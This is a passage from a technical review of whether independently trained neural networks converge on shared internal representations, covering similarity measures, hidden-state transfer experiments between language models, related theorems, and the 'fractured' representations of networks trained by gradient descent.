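Together with the results of You and colleagues, this supports limited convergence. Among the models in the original test, the representations of stronger vision and language models matched more closely in which items were among each other's nearest 1%. Exact distances did not converge in the same way, and the match did not extend to the closest neighbours in much larger collections. The models may still share an overall arrangement, but none of the three studies establishes this.

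Even the supported part doesn't show that the common structure is a model of reality. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data would also lead models to similar broad categories. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware suits some designs better than others.

### Agreement between language models

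Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models on ordinary web text. They ranked the distances between passages in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of passages but only about 0.10 among the nearest neighbours, and it rose steadily as they included more distant passages.

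This result can be consistent with that of Gröger and colleagues, who found more convincing evidence for local agreement than for global agreement. They asked which kind of agreement increases with capability, whereas Wu and Khosla compared the strength of the two kinds within a given pair of models. Global agreement can be stronger in every pair without growing as models improve. Distances among near neighbours also span a narrow range, which may lower the correlation because small differences can then change the ranking.

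Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on by changing the sentences given to one model but not the other. Of the changes they tried, altering logical scope reduced agreement the most, more than altering syntax or who did what to whom. Scope determines whether "every student did not pass" means that none passed or that not all did. Agreement was also lower for lists of words and for grammatical nonsense. The agreement therefore depends on more than which words appear in a sentence.

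Some of the similarity between language models comes from architecture rather than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of representational similarity, of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained models. A high raw CKA after training is therefore not enough to show that training made the models' representations more alike.

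Models trained on different languages provide a harder test. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language. The average CKA at the last layer rose steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Larger models from different developers had much less similar representations than the English and Chinese versions of Pythia. This suggests that a common architecture or training recipe matters too, although the pairs also differed in language and data.

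### When agreement arises

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights and measured the correlation between each pair's representations after rotating one to best match the other. Nearly all the eventual agreement appeared within the first pass through the data, well before accuracy stopped improving. If models converge because only a few representations can solve difficult tasks, agreement should have kept growing as they improved.

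Kapoor and colleagues also compared small Pythia language models at 154 checkpoints. Agreement between the models' representations peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined slightly, while next-token prediction kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. They attribute the early agreement to the statistics of the shared inputs and to biases in the architectures, rather than to the final solution of the task. They caution that their measures might miss subtle later changes.

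Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found similar timing when they compared checkpoints of Pythia with a finished model of Mamba, an architecture without attention. Pythia's neighbours matched Mamba's by step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training. That is roughly 10 billion tokens, close to the peak that Kapoor and colleagues found, but Pythia's overall geometry took much longer to settle.

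This timing is a problem for the argument that many tasks force models to agree, at least as an account of a single training run. It doesn't rule out the trend that Huh and colleagues found across finished models of different capability, because larger models might reach a higher level of agreement even if both large and small models reach most of their own level early. Kapoor and colleagues also compared models trained on the same kind of data, and agreement between vision and language could develop more slowly. Measuring the agreement of several sizes of language model with a fixed vision model throughout pretraining would help decide between these possibilities.

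Agreement also depends on the inputs used to test it. When Kapoor and colleagues gave their image classifiers unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with the wrong textures, the early layers still agreed about as well as before. The later layers agreed less, especially on the kinds of image the networks classified poorly.

### Noise, sample size and training method

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied what determines agreement in networks simple enough for an exact calculation. Two linear networks learn the same rule from separate examples, each with its own random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the true rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. If α is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs to the network, the correlation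 between the two learned representations is

SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

The formula gives these values:

| α | SNR = 1 | SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A cleaner signal always improves agreement between the two networks, but more data can first reduce it. The correlation between their representations falls to zero at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where each network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. Each network then also fits the noise in its examples, and this noise differs between the two. With more examples, the noise averages out and both networks approach the true rule.

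Umar and Laio found the same pattern in networks with ReLU neurons and in image classifiers trained on separate parts of a dataset. Agreement dipped near the threshold but did not fall to zero. Wrong labels reduced it in the same way as noise.

Networks could also agree more without performing better. With plenty of examples, networks trained on cleaner data agreed more than those trained on noisier data, but their errors were almost as large. With very few examples, the networks with the higher signal-to-noise ratio still agreed more but made larger errors, probably because missing a strong signal produces a larger error than missing a weak one. Agreement is therefore not a reliable substitute for a test of performance. These were small networks that each handled one kind of data, so the results don't show how close any large language model is to such a threshold.

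More data also may not make models' representations more alike if training leaves some of the geometry undetermined. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a representation and then reconstructs the input from it. Because the second part can undo any stretching of the representation by the first, the random starting weights determine which version each network learns, and CKA between networks stays below 1 however much data they are trained on. Weight decay removes this freedom by favouring one version. Several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet the proof's assumptions, so the result shows only that such differences can persist, not that they usually do.

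### Agreement is not low entropy

Agreement between models is different from low entropy. CKA and mKNN compare two sets of representations, while effective rank and the other entropy measures describe the spread within one set. The two cubes in the opening section matched perfectly even though each used every direction evenly, and the two lines did not match even though each used only one direction.

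Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the 1.4-billion-weight versions of two language models, Pythia and Mamba. A single direction held a disproportionate share of the variance in Pythia, while Mamba's variance was spread much more evenly. Mamba also had the higher effective rank in all but the final layers. Yet when they compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens of web text, the two models agreed closely at matching depths. Some of this agreement may come from repeated words, since occurrences of the same word are likely to be close together in any language model.

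Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that Pythia's dominant direction made little difference to the facts they could read from the hidden states. They trained classifiers to identify facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. Removing the strongest directions reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both models, and the classifiers needed a similar number of directions in each. Two models can therefore differ greatly in effective rank but have similar neighbours and similarly accessible facts.

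Timing in pretraining also distinguishes agreement between models from a fall in effective rank. Pythia's neighbours already matched Mamba's by step 5,000, while Billa found that the effective rank of Pythia-2.8B was still falling between step 100,000 and the end of training. That late fall cannot have produced the earlier agreement.

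## Whether one model can use another's representations

One model may be unable to use another's hidden states even if both represent exactly the same relationships between inputs. Suppose one model stores an animal's size in the first number of its hidden state and its habitat in the second, and a later layer uses the first number to answer questions about size. Another model stores the same facts in the opposite order. The distances between animals are the same in both models, so similarity scores such as CKA are perfect. But if a hidden state were copied from the second model into the first, the later layer would use the habitat number to answer questions about size.

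*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. Sparse autoencoders fitted to one copy's hidden states sometimes reconstructed another copy's states less accurately than the average state would. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for the average, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. After one copy's states were rotated to match the other's, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

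Even the best rotation of one model's representations onto another's may not make them usable. The two models could match closely in the high-variance directions that dominate CKA but differ in the lower-variance directions that later layers depend on. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (Fatehi, 2026) cites an experiment in which hidden states projected from another language model had no effect on Mistral-7B's output.

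### The swap test

A more direct test replaces a hidden state in one model, the recipient, with a hidden state from another, the donor. If the recipient's answer changes accordingly, its later layers can use the donor's representation.

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to factual recall. In one example, the recipient model is given "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers convert the donor's hidden state at the word "France" to the recipient's coordinates and substitute it for the recipient's state at "Germany". The recipient then answers "Paris".

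The test relies on a common account of how language models recall facts, in which the early and middle layers build a hidden state at the last token of the subject, and later layers use that state as a key to look up the answer in the model's weights. The researchers swap the key, so the recipient still has to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights.

They convert a donor key z_A into a recipient key with

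ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average keys of the two models, R is a rotation and s is a single scale factor. For example, suppose the donor's average is (2, 1) and its key for "France" is (5, 1). Subtracting the average leaves (3, 0). If R is a quarter turn anticlockwise and s is 2, the result is (0, 6), and adding a recipient average of (4, −1) gives (4, 5).

No gradient descent is involved, because both R and s come from a direct calculation. The researchers collect the centred keys for the same facts in two tables, Z_A and Z_B, with one column per fact. They compute the singular value decomposition

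Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and set R = UVᵀ, which is the rotation that brings the donor's keys as close as possible to the recipient's. The scale s is the overall size of Z_B divided by that of Z_A. "Rotation" here includes reflections, and a similar map that preserves angles as far as possible when the two models have hidden states of different widths.

### Results on factual recall

Cheng and colleagues used 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion weights, and tested 20 donor-recipient pairs. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models could recall on their own. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of these, chose the layers for the swap using a second set, and measured transfer on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set.

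Transfer accuracy is the share of swaps after which the recipient gives the donor's answer. The table shows the results across the 20 pairs.

| State put into the recipient | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own key for the new subject | 55% | 44% to 65% |
| The donor's key after rotation and scaling | 41% | 34% to 46% |
| Best control, such as a random or shuffled rotation | — | 0.6% to 2.2% |

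The recipient's own key is the fairest standard of comparison because it needs no conversion. It fails almost half the time, perhaps because other tokens already contain information about Germany by the layer where the swap happens. A donor's key works about three quarters as well as the recipient's own.

More flexible maps rarely did better. Ridge regression can stretch and skew the keys as well as rotate them, but it transferred significantly worse than the rotation in 11 of 20 pairs and better in only one. Much of this seems to be because ridge regression pulls its predictions toward the average, which shortens the keys. After the researchers restored the lost length, it was worse in only three pairs and better in four. Choosing s to minimise the average error also shortens the converted keys, and this made the rotation worse in 13 pairs. Converted keys can therefore be closer to their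 targets on average but less usable.

The rotations also work in sequence. Rotating from model A to B and then to C kept a median 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. Errors should have built up along the way if each rotation had only fitted the peculiarities of one pair of models.

When the transfer used only the 256 strongest principal components of each model's keys, it kept a median 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Most of what the recipient needs to identify a subject is therefore in far fewer directions than the hidden state has. But the experiment used fully trained models, so it can't show whether training had reduced the number of directions.

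### What the swap test covers

The prompts were short, with one subject and one relation, so the result may not extend to an argument or a plan that builds up over many tokens. The answers also came from the recipient's own weights, so a successful swap shows that the donor's representation can determine which subject the recipient retrieves facts about, but not that it can supply a fact the recipient never learned.

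Cheng and colleagues also tested "dark memories", facts that a model stores but fails to produce when asked. A rotated donor key recovered 18% of them from the recipient's own stored knowledge, compared with 1.1% or less for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). The researchers infer that recall sometimes fails because the key is poor, not because the knowledge is missing.

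The models had also learned from much of the same internet text, so they might share the structure of that text rather than the structure of the world. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* partly addresses this by using models that each learned a different language. For a sentence's hidden state in one model, the nearest hidden state in another was that of its translation 0.2% of the time without conversion and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. But finding the nearest match is easier than making another model use the hidden state, and texts in different languages often describe the same events.

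Fatehi tried a harder case, passing representations from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, to four language models trained on text. A linear map, fitted by ridge regression on 8,319 genes, converted Evo 2's representation of a gene into the language model's representation of that gene's name and description. The language model then answered five-choice questions about genes it received only as converted representations. Accuracy rose from chance (20%) to between 37% and 46%, while shuffled DNA had no effect.

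As in Plato's Key, the donor mainly served to identify the item, in this case a gene. Swapping in a different gene removed the effect, and using the text representation of the most similar known gene gave most of the gain. Fatehi also found that a rotation worked as well as ridge regression for mapping between language models, but worse for mapping from the DNA model. Many directions in a DNA model may encode details that are absent from descriptions of genes, and a rotation between spaces of equal width can't discard them. The simple conversion in Plato's Key may therefore depend on the models having learned from the same kind of data.

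Other methods transfer more than a single subject but rely on more training. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) used a linear map to carry steering vectors, which push a model's output toward a concept such as happiness, between models. Wang (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a network to merge one model's stored attention data with another's, and accuracy was 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text. Gutfreund (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, trained a translator for this kind of data that worked across 12 language models and 17 benchmarks. These systems show that transfer is useful in longer tasks, but they are weaker evidence of a shared geometry, because a trained translator can learn to convert between quite different geometries.

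### Translation without pairs

All the rotations so far required paired examples, such as the same fact in both models. If two representations have the same distinctive shape, it may be possible to match them without pairs. For example, a triangle with three different sides fits onto a copy of itself in only one way, so its shape alone determines which corners correspond, whereas an equilateral triangle fits in several ways.

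In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's text embeddings into another's. Search systems use these vectors to compare documents. The researchers trained networks to map each model's vectors into and out of a common space, without using any documents embedded by both models. The training rewarded translations that were hard to distinguish from the other model's real vectors and that returned to the original when translated back. The translated vectors were close to those the other model would have produced, and the researchers could infer sensitive information about the documents from them.

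This is stronger evidence of a common shape than a fitted rotation, because there were no matched pairs to learn from. However, it concerns vectors designed for comparing texts, not the hidden states a language model uses to compute its next token.

### A theorem about joint-embedding models

Some researchers have tried to prove that models' representations must converge. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar representations to two related inputs, called a positive pair. A second term in the loss prevents a JEPA from giving every input the same representation.

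The theorem assumes an idealised world with a finite number of states. Every state appears in each kind of data, such as images or text, in a form specific to that kind, and different states never look the same. The probability that two states form a positive pair must be the same in every kind of data, and all the best solutions to the training problem must be rotations of one another. Under these conditions, separately trained JEPAs that reach a best solution learn the same representation up to a rotation.

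The proof works by relabeling each photograph and caption with the state it shows, which makes the image problem and the text problem the same. Any solution to one therefore solves the other, and by assumption all solutions are rotations of one another.

That last assumption is the hardest to establish. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for JEPAs whose representations must have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions, if there is a spectral gap. Suppose there are four equally common states, which are a running dog, a sleeping dog, a moving bus and a parked bus. In a positive pair, each state is matched with itself with probability 0.5, with the other state of the same object with probability 0.4, and with each remaining state with probability 0.05. The matrix of these probabilities has eigenvalues of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

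The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to a constant, which the rules exclude. A JEPA with one number per representation will use the direction with eigenvalue 0.8, which separates dogs from buses, because a positive pair seldom contains both a dog and a bus. Since 0.8 is larger than 0.1, this solution is unique apart from its sign. If each representation has two numbers, the second could record whether the object is moving, or only whether a dog is running. Both have an eigenvalue of 0.1, so two models could learn different ones and the theorem would not apply.

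Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, found a problem with the simplest reading of the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun often describe a good positive pair as two observations of one scene. If both always show exactly the same state, the probabilities in the example become 1 for the same state and 0 for the rest, and every eigenvalue is 1. One model could then separate dogs from buses while another separates moving things from still ones, and both would be perfect solutions even though no rotation would match them.

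The theorem still holds if pairs also join related states, as its formal statement allows, but then someone has to show that real training pairs produce the gap it requires. Li adds that captions describe only part of an image, which violates the assumption that different states always look different. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real data lose information and that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

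### Why next-token prediction may be slow

The theory also distinguishes a scene from incidental details, such as the wording of a caption. Two captions by different people share the scene but not the wording, so training a model to match them favors representations that leave out the wording. Two fragments of one caption share both. Balestriero and LeCun call the first kind of pair a good view and the second a bad view. They prove that directions encoding incidental details can't match another kind of data under any rotation.

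They place next-token prediction among the bad views. If h is the hidden state for the text so far and w_y is the output vector of the correct next token, the loss is

−h·w_y + ln Σ exp(h·w_v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The first term pulls h toward the vector of the next token, and the second keeps all the representations from collapsing together. The two halves of the pair are a text and its continuation, which usually share an author and a style as well as a subject.

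Next-token prediction can also bring the representations of two descriptions of one scene closer together indirectly, if the same token follows both. But one token carries little information about a scene, and common tokens such as "the" follow texts about everything. On this account, a language model needs an enormous amount of text for these weak links to bring together descriptions of the same thing. This argument is not a theorem, because the proof about incidental details assumes a single encoder, while next-token prediction uses separate vectors for contexts and tokens.

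To compare the methods, the researchers trained text encoders with 109 million weights on texts attached to web images. They used mKNN to measure each encoder's agreement with the vision model DINOv2 on the 1,024 images from the original Platonic test. The encoder trained on good views scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while the one trained on next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million. The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison.

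That figure probably exaggerates the difference. Each good-view sample contained three texts, so the good-view model used only 14 times fewer tokens. The next-token model might also have reached the same agreement sooner, but the researchers scored none of its earlier checkpoints. The runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and the researchers tuned their settings only for the good-view model. In a more convincing comparison, with a smaller encoder and 21.6 million samples for each method, good views scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071.

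Good views also require knowing which texts describe the same image, and ordinary text lacks that information. An image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image, and its vision component had learned from paired images and text. When the researchers replaced these captions with a paraphrase made from text alone, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This matters most for their claim that a small encoder agrees with DINOv2 better than Qwen2.5-72B does (0.184 versus 0.154), and less for the comparison between training methods, which used identical texts.

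The theory also does not explain the result in Plato's Key, where every model learned by next-token prediction. Balestriero and LeCun show that this loss determines the hidden states at best up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch them as well as rotate them. If a rotation is enough to map one language model's hidden states onto another's, something else about training must tend to give those states similar proportions.

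### A proof that relies on noise

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study embedded deep linear networks, which consist of linear layers between two fixed, invertible matrices. They call two networks perfectly Platonic if every layer of one has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

Most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property, because later layers can undo any stretching by earlier ones. But Ziyin and Chuang prove that when the entropic term described earlier is added to the loss, there is a single best solution, apart from rotations, and that it is perfectly Platonic. Two such networks reach it even if they differ in width, depth and training data.

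In the JEPA theorem, agreement comes from the training pairs, regardless of the method used to find the solution. Here it comes from the random batches of stochastic gradient descent, and it can break if each update is computed from the whole dataset or if the training data are unrelated.

The proof applies only to linear networks at the end of training. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement between image classifiers appeared within the first pass through the data. Noise might explain why finished models differ by little more than a rotation, but it explains such early agreement less naturally.

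### Shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, ask what models could be converging on. They suggest that it is a list of which attributes each object has, and write a representation as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes object X has. M gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry. Each column of A is the direction a model uses for one attribute, and η is noise. Z is the same for every model, while A, M and η differ between models.

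The researchers assume that each object has few attributes, that different attributes have almost perpendicular directions, that the attributes' strengths stay within limits and that the noise is small. They prove that two objects with enough attributes in common will be close together in every model that meets these assumptions, though the exact distances can differ between models.

Suppose object P shares three of its four attributes with Q and only one with R. If a model gives each attribute a strength of 0.5, the similarity is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 between P and Q and 0.25 between P and R. Another model might use a strength of 0.6 for the attribute that P shares with R and about 0.46 for the three it shares with Q. The similarities are then 0.64 and 0.36. Q is still closer to P than R is, but by less. This matches the finding in the previous section that models agree more reliably about neighbours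 than about distances.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by using sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from several models. These sparse features often agreed more between image and text models than the original representations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if more data reduces noise. The results support the theoretical model, but the proof assumes the shared list of attributes rather than deriving it.

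### Whether the hypothesis is now validated

Two days after Plato's Key appeared, Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that neural networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that laboratories are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. If so, Trask expects that developers could reuse old neurons instead of training new ones. Trask also expects that progress would then speed up before leveling off as models ran out of new concepts, and that the worst risks of self-improving AI would recede.

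Plato's Key supports part of this reading. Separately trained language models represent the subjects of simple facts similarly enough that one model can use another's representations. Similarity scores alone could not establish this. The chained rotations also suggest that many models share this structure.

Two models whose representations match after a rotation may still have no individual neurons in common, because a rotation can mix thousands of neurons into each new number. If the models had the same neurons in a different order, reordering them would be enough to make the representations match.

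Trask also supposes that 99.99% of what training produces is already available in earlier models. Plato's Key didn't measure this. Its main test excluded every fact that either model failed to recall, so it can't show how much one model knows that another doesn't, or how many concepts remain to be learned. The predicted plateau therefore doesn't follow from the paper's results. The claim that models converge even when they learn from images instead of text goes even further beyond the evidence, since all 12 models in Plato's Key were language models and a rotation was not enough for the DNA model.

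The proofs show that representations can converge and identify conditions that would make them do so, but no one has shown that large language models meet those conditions. One proof covers JEPAs in an idealised world, another covers linear networks, and the linear-structure analysis assumes a shared signal from the start.

### Whether shared structure represents reality

Even complete agreement between models wouldn't establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a state in an animal's brain becomes active whenever the animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. Jerry Fodor asked why the state should mean "dog", so that its response to the horse is a mistake, rather than "dog or horse in poor light", so that the response is correct. Correlation can't determine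 which meaning is right, because the state correlates with both.

Comparing two models doesn't settle what a state means, since both could have the same ambiguous state. Landau and Keren conclude that agreement between models supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They turn to theories in which a state's meaning depends on its function. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a system's states can acquire meaning through learning if they reliably contribute to the system's success and other parts of the system use them.

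The swap test provides some evidence of this kind, since it shows that later layers use a state to retrieve an answer about France. That goes beyond correlation, but it doesn't determine whether the state represents the country or the way people write about it, because either would lead the model to answer "Paris".

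## Whether models with the same outputs are organised alike inside

Two networks can give the same output for every input but have very different hidden states. The simplest case is a network with two linear layers, which turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x and then into an output:

y = W₂W₁x

For any matrix Q that has an inverse, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden state becomes Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

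Suppose each hidden state holds one number for an animal's size and one for its habitat, and the output is three times the size number plus the habitat number. If Q multiplies the size number by 6, the second layer's weight on size must drop from 3 to 0.5 to keep the output the same.

| Animal | Original hidden state | New hidden state | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (−1, 2) | (−6, 2) | −1 |
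| Horse | (1, 2) | (6, 2) | 5 |
| Minnow | (−1, −2) | (−6, −2) | −5 |
| Shark | (1, −2) | (6, −2) | 1 |

The mouse's nearest neighbour is the horse in the original network and the minnow in the new one. Every other animal's nearest neighbour changes too, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0. CKA between the two networks is 0.35, and effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.38.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network with a wide enough hidden layer. The hidden layer can carry details of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel them. This allows almost any arrangement of hidden states, which the researchers demonstrated by picking a solution whose hidden states form an elephant. They also reshaped the activations of a ReLU digit classifier into a picture of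 two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

In the linear case, performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs depend only on the product W₂W₁, so neither narrows the choice of hidden states. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow it. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected extra loss grows with the sum of all the squared hidden values and squared output weights. For the four animals, this sum is 30 in the original network and about 161 in the new one. The lowest possible sum is about 14.4, for a network that places the animals along a single line in the order of their outputs.

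Favouring robust weights or small weights, as weight decay does for the latter, can therefore produce compact hidden states that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues suggest that this may be why separate networks often end up with similar representations. However, their analysis covers all possible solutions and doesn't show which ones gradient descent reaches.

### What a language model's outputs determine

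The last step of a language model resembles the second layer of this network. If f(x) is the last hidden state for a text x, and g(y) is the output vector for token y, the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing y with some fixed token y₀ gives

ln [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Each token gives one such equation. With enough tokens whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, the probabilities and output vectors together determine f(x). So if two models of the same width give exactly the same probabilities for every text, an invertible linear map converts one model's last hidden states into the other's. This map is the Q in the animal example, so models with identical outputs can still differ in effective rank and nearest neighbours. The result also applies only to the last layer.

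Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with nearly the same outputs must also have similar representations. They measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. They constructed pairs of models whose hidden states form one cluster per label, with the clusters in a different order in each model. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident without moving the clusters.

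| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation is 1 when a linear map converts one set of hidden states perfectly into the other. Here it stays near zero while the outputs become almost identical.

This is possible because KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose two models are both nearly certain that a photograph shows a truck. One gives "automobile" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "horse" 1 in a billion, and the other swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.001, but their log-probabilities for both labels differ by 11.5, and these differences reflect where the clusters lie.

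Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in real image classifiers. After one training run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and after another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. But the classifiers had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, and the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1. This result shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

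In follow-up work, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for a different measure of closeness, the distance between logits, which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* shows that if the logits of two models are close enough on average, their last hidden states must be nearly related by a linear map. KL divergence bounds the squared distance between logits only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and the bound is then 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million and the guarantee from KL divergence is useless in practice.

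The difference between having the same outputs and being organised alike inside matters when developers train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". In experiments on images, students that copied the teacher's probabilities could match its predictions but lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's hidden states. Students that copied the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better.

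### Two networks that draw the same skull

A linear map between hidden states doesn't reveal whether a network computes a concept once or several times. Kumar and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image of its entire output. Researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activity as an image in the same way.

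One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images that were each generated by a neural network. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally added neurons to produce the next generation. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that generated it into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave a copy of that architecture new random weights and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

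The two skulls look the same, but the networks' hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture become symmetrical only at the output layer, and earlier neurons show an irregular patchwork. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing also disturbs unrelated things.

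The researchers compared the two networks by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the image. In the evolved network, varying one weight opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. Most changes keep the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. The researchers selected the examples in the paper but published the complete set.

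The patchwork might come from looking at individual neurons, since a rotation can mix tidy features together. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined principal components and varied many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any image resembled a skull, and later images built on it. The network trained by gradient descent had to match the finished image from the start. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to match a fixed target image, so a fixed objective may matter more than gradient descent.

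Testing the effects of changing single weights also gives the evolved network an advantage. People selected its ancestors for the images that small weight changes produced, so this selection may have favoured networks in which such changes have attractive effects. The network trained by gradient descent did not go through this selection. The experiment shows that very differently organised networks can produce identical outputs, but the comparison isn't a neutral measure of how disorganised trained networks usually are.

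### From one image to a language model

Representing symmetry as a general rule has little benefit for a network that draws only one skull. Arithmetic, however, appears in many settings in a language model's training data, and one general method might be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify a network's representations of the two halves, but they expect fracture to persist where data are scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge.

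Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but could not do the same with words.

Such errors are weak evidence about internal organisation. A model with a single mechanism for addition would still fail on the question about chickens if an earlier layer passed it the wrong numbers. Correct answers don't show how a model is organised either, since the network trained to reproduce the skull was fractured inside even though its copy was perfect. Kumar and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who looked inside it found many narrow rules for particular squares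 where a few general rules would have been enough.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations may be equivalent on everything observed so far but respond differently to an intervention. Varying a weight is one such intervention, which is why it could distinguish the two skull networks when their images could not.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points the other way. It tests transformers on artificial sequences generated by five independent processes with three states each. A network could track the probability of every combination of states, which would take 242 dimensions (3⁵ = 243 probabilities that must add up to one), or track each process separately, which would take 10 (two per process). The transformers learned to track them separately. Ordinary training can therefore lead a network to represent independent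 processes separately, at least when the data divide neatly into parts. But this result concerns the geometry of the hidden states, and a network could still use duplicated circuits to compute each part.

### The case that networks are already clean

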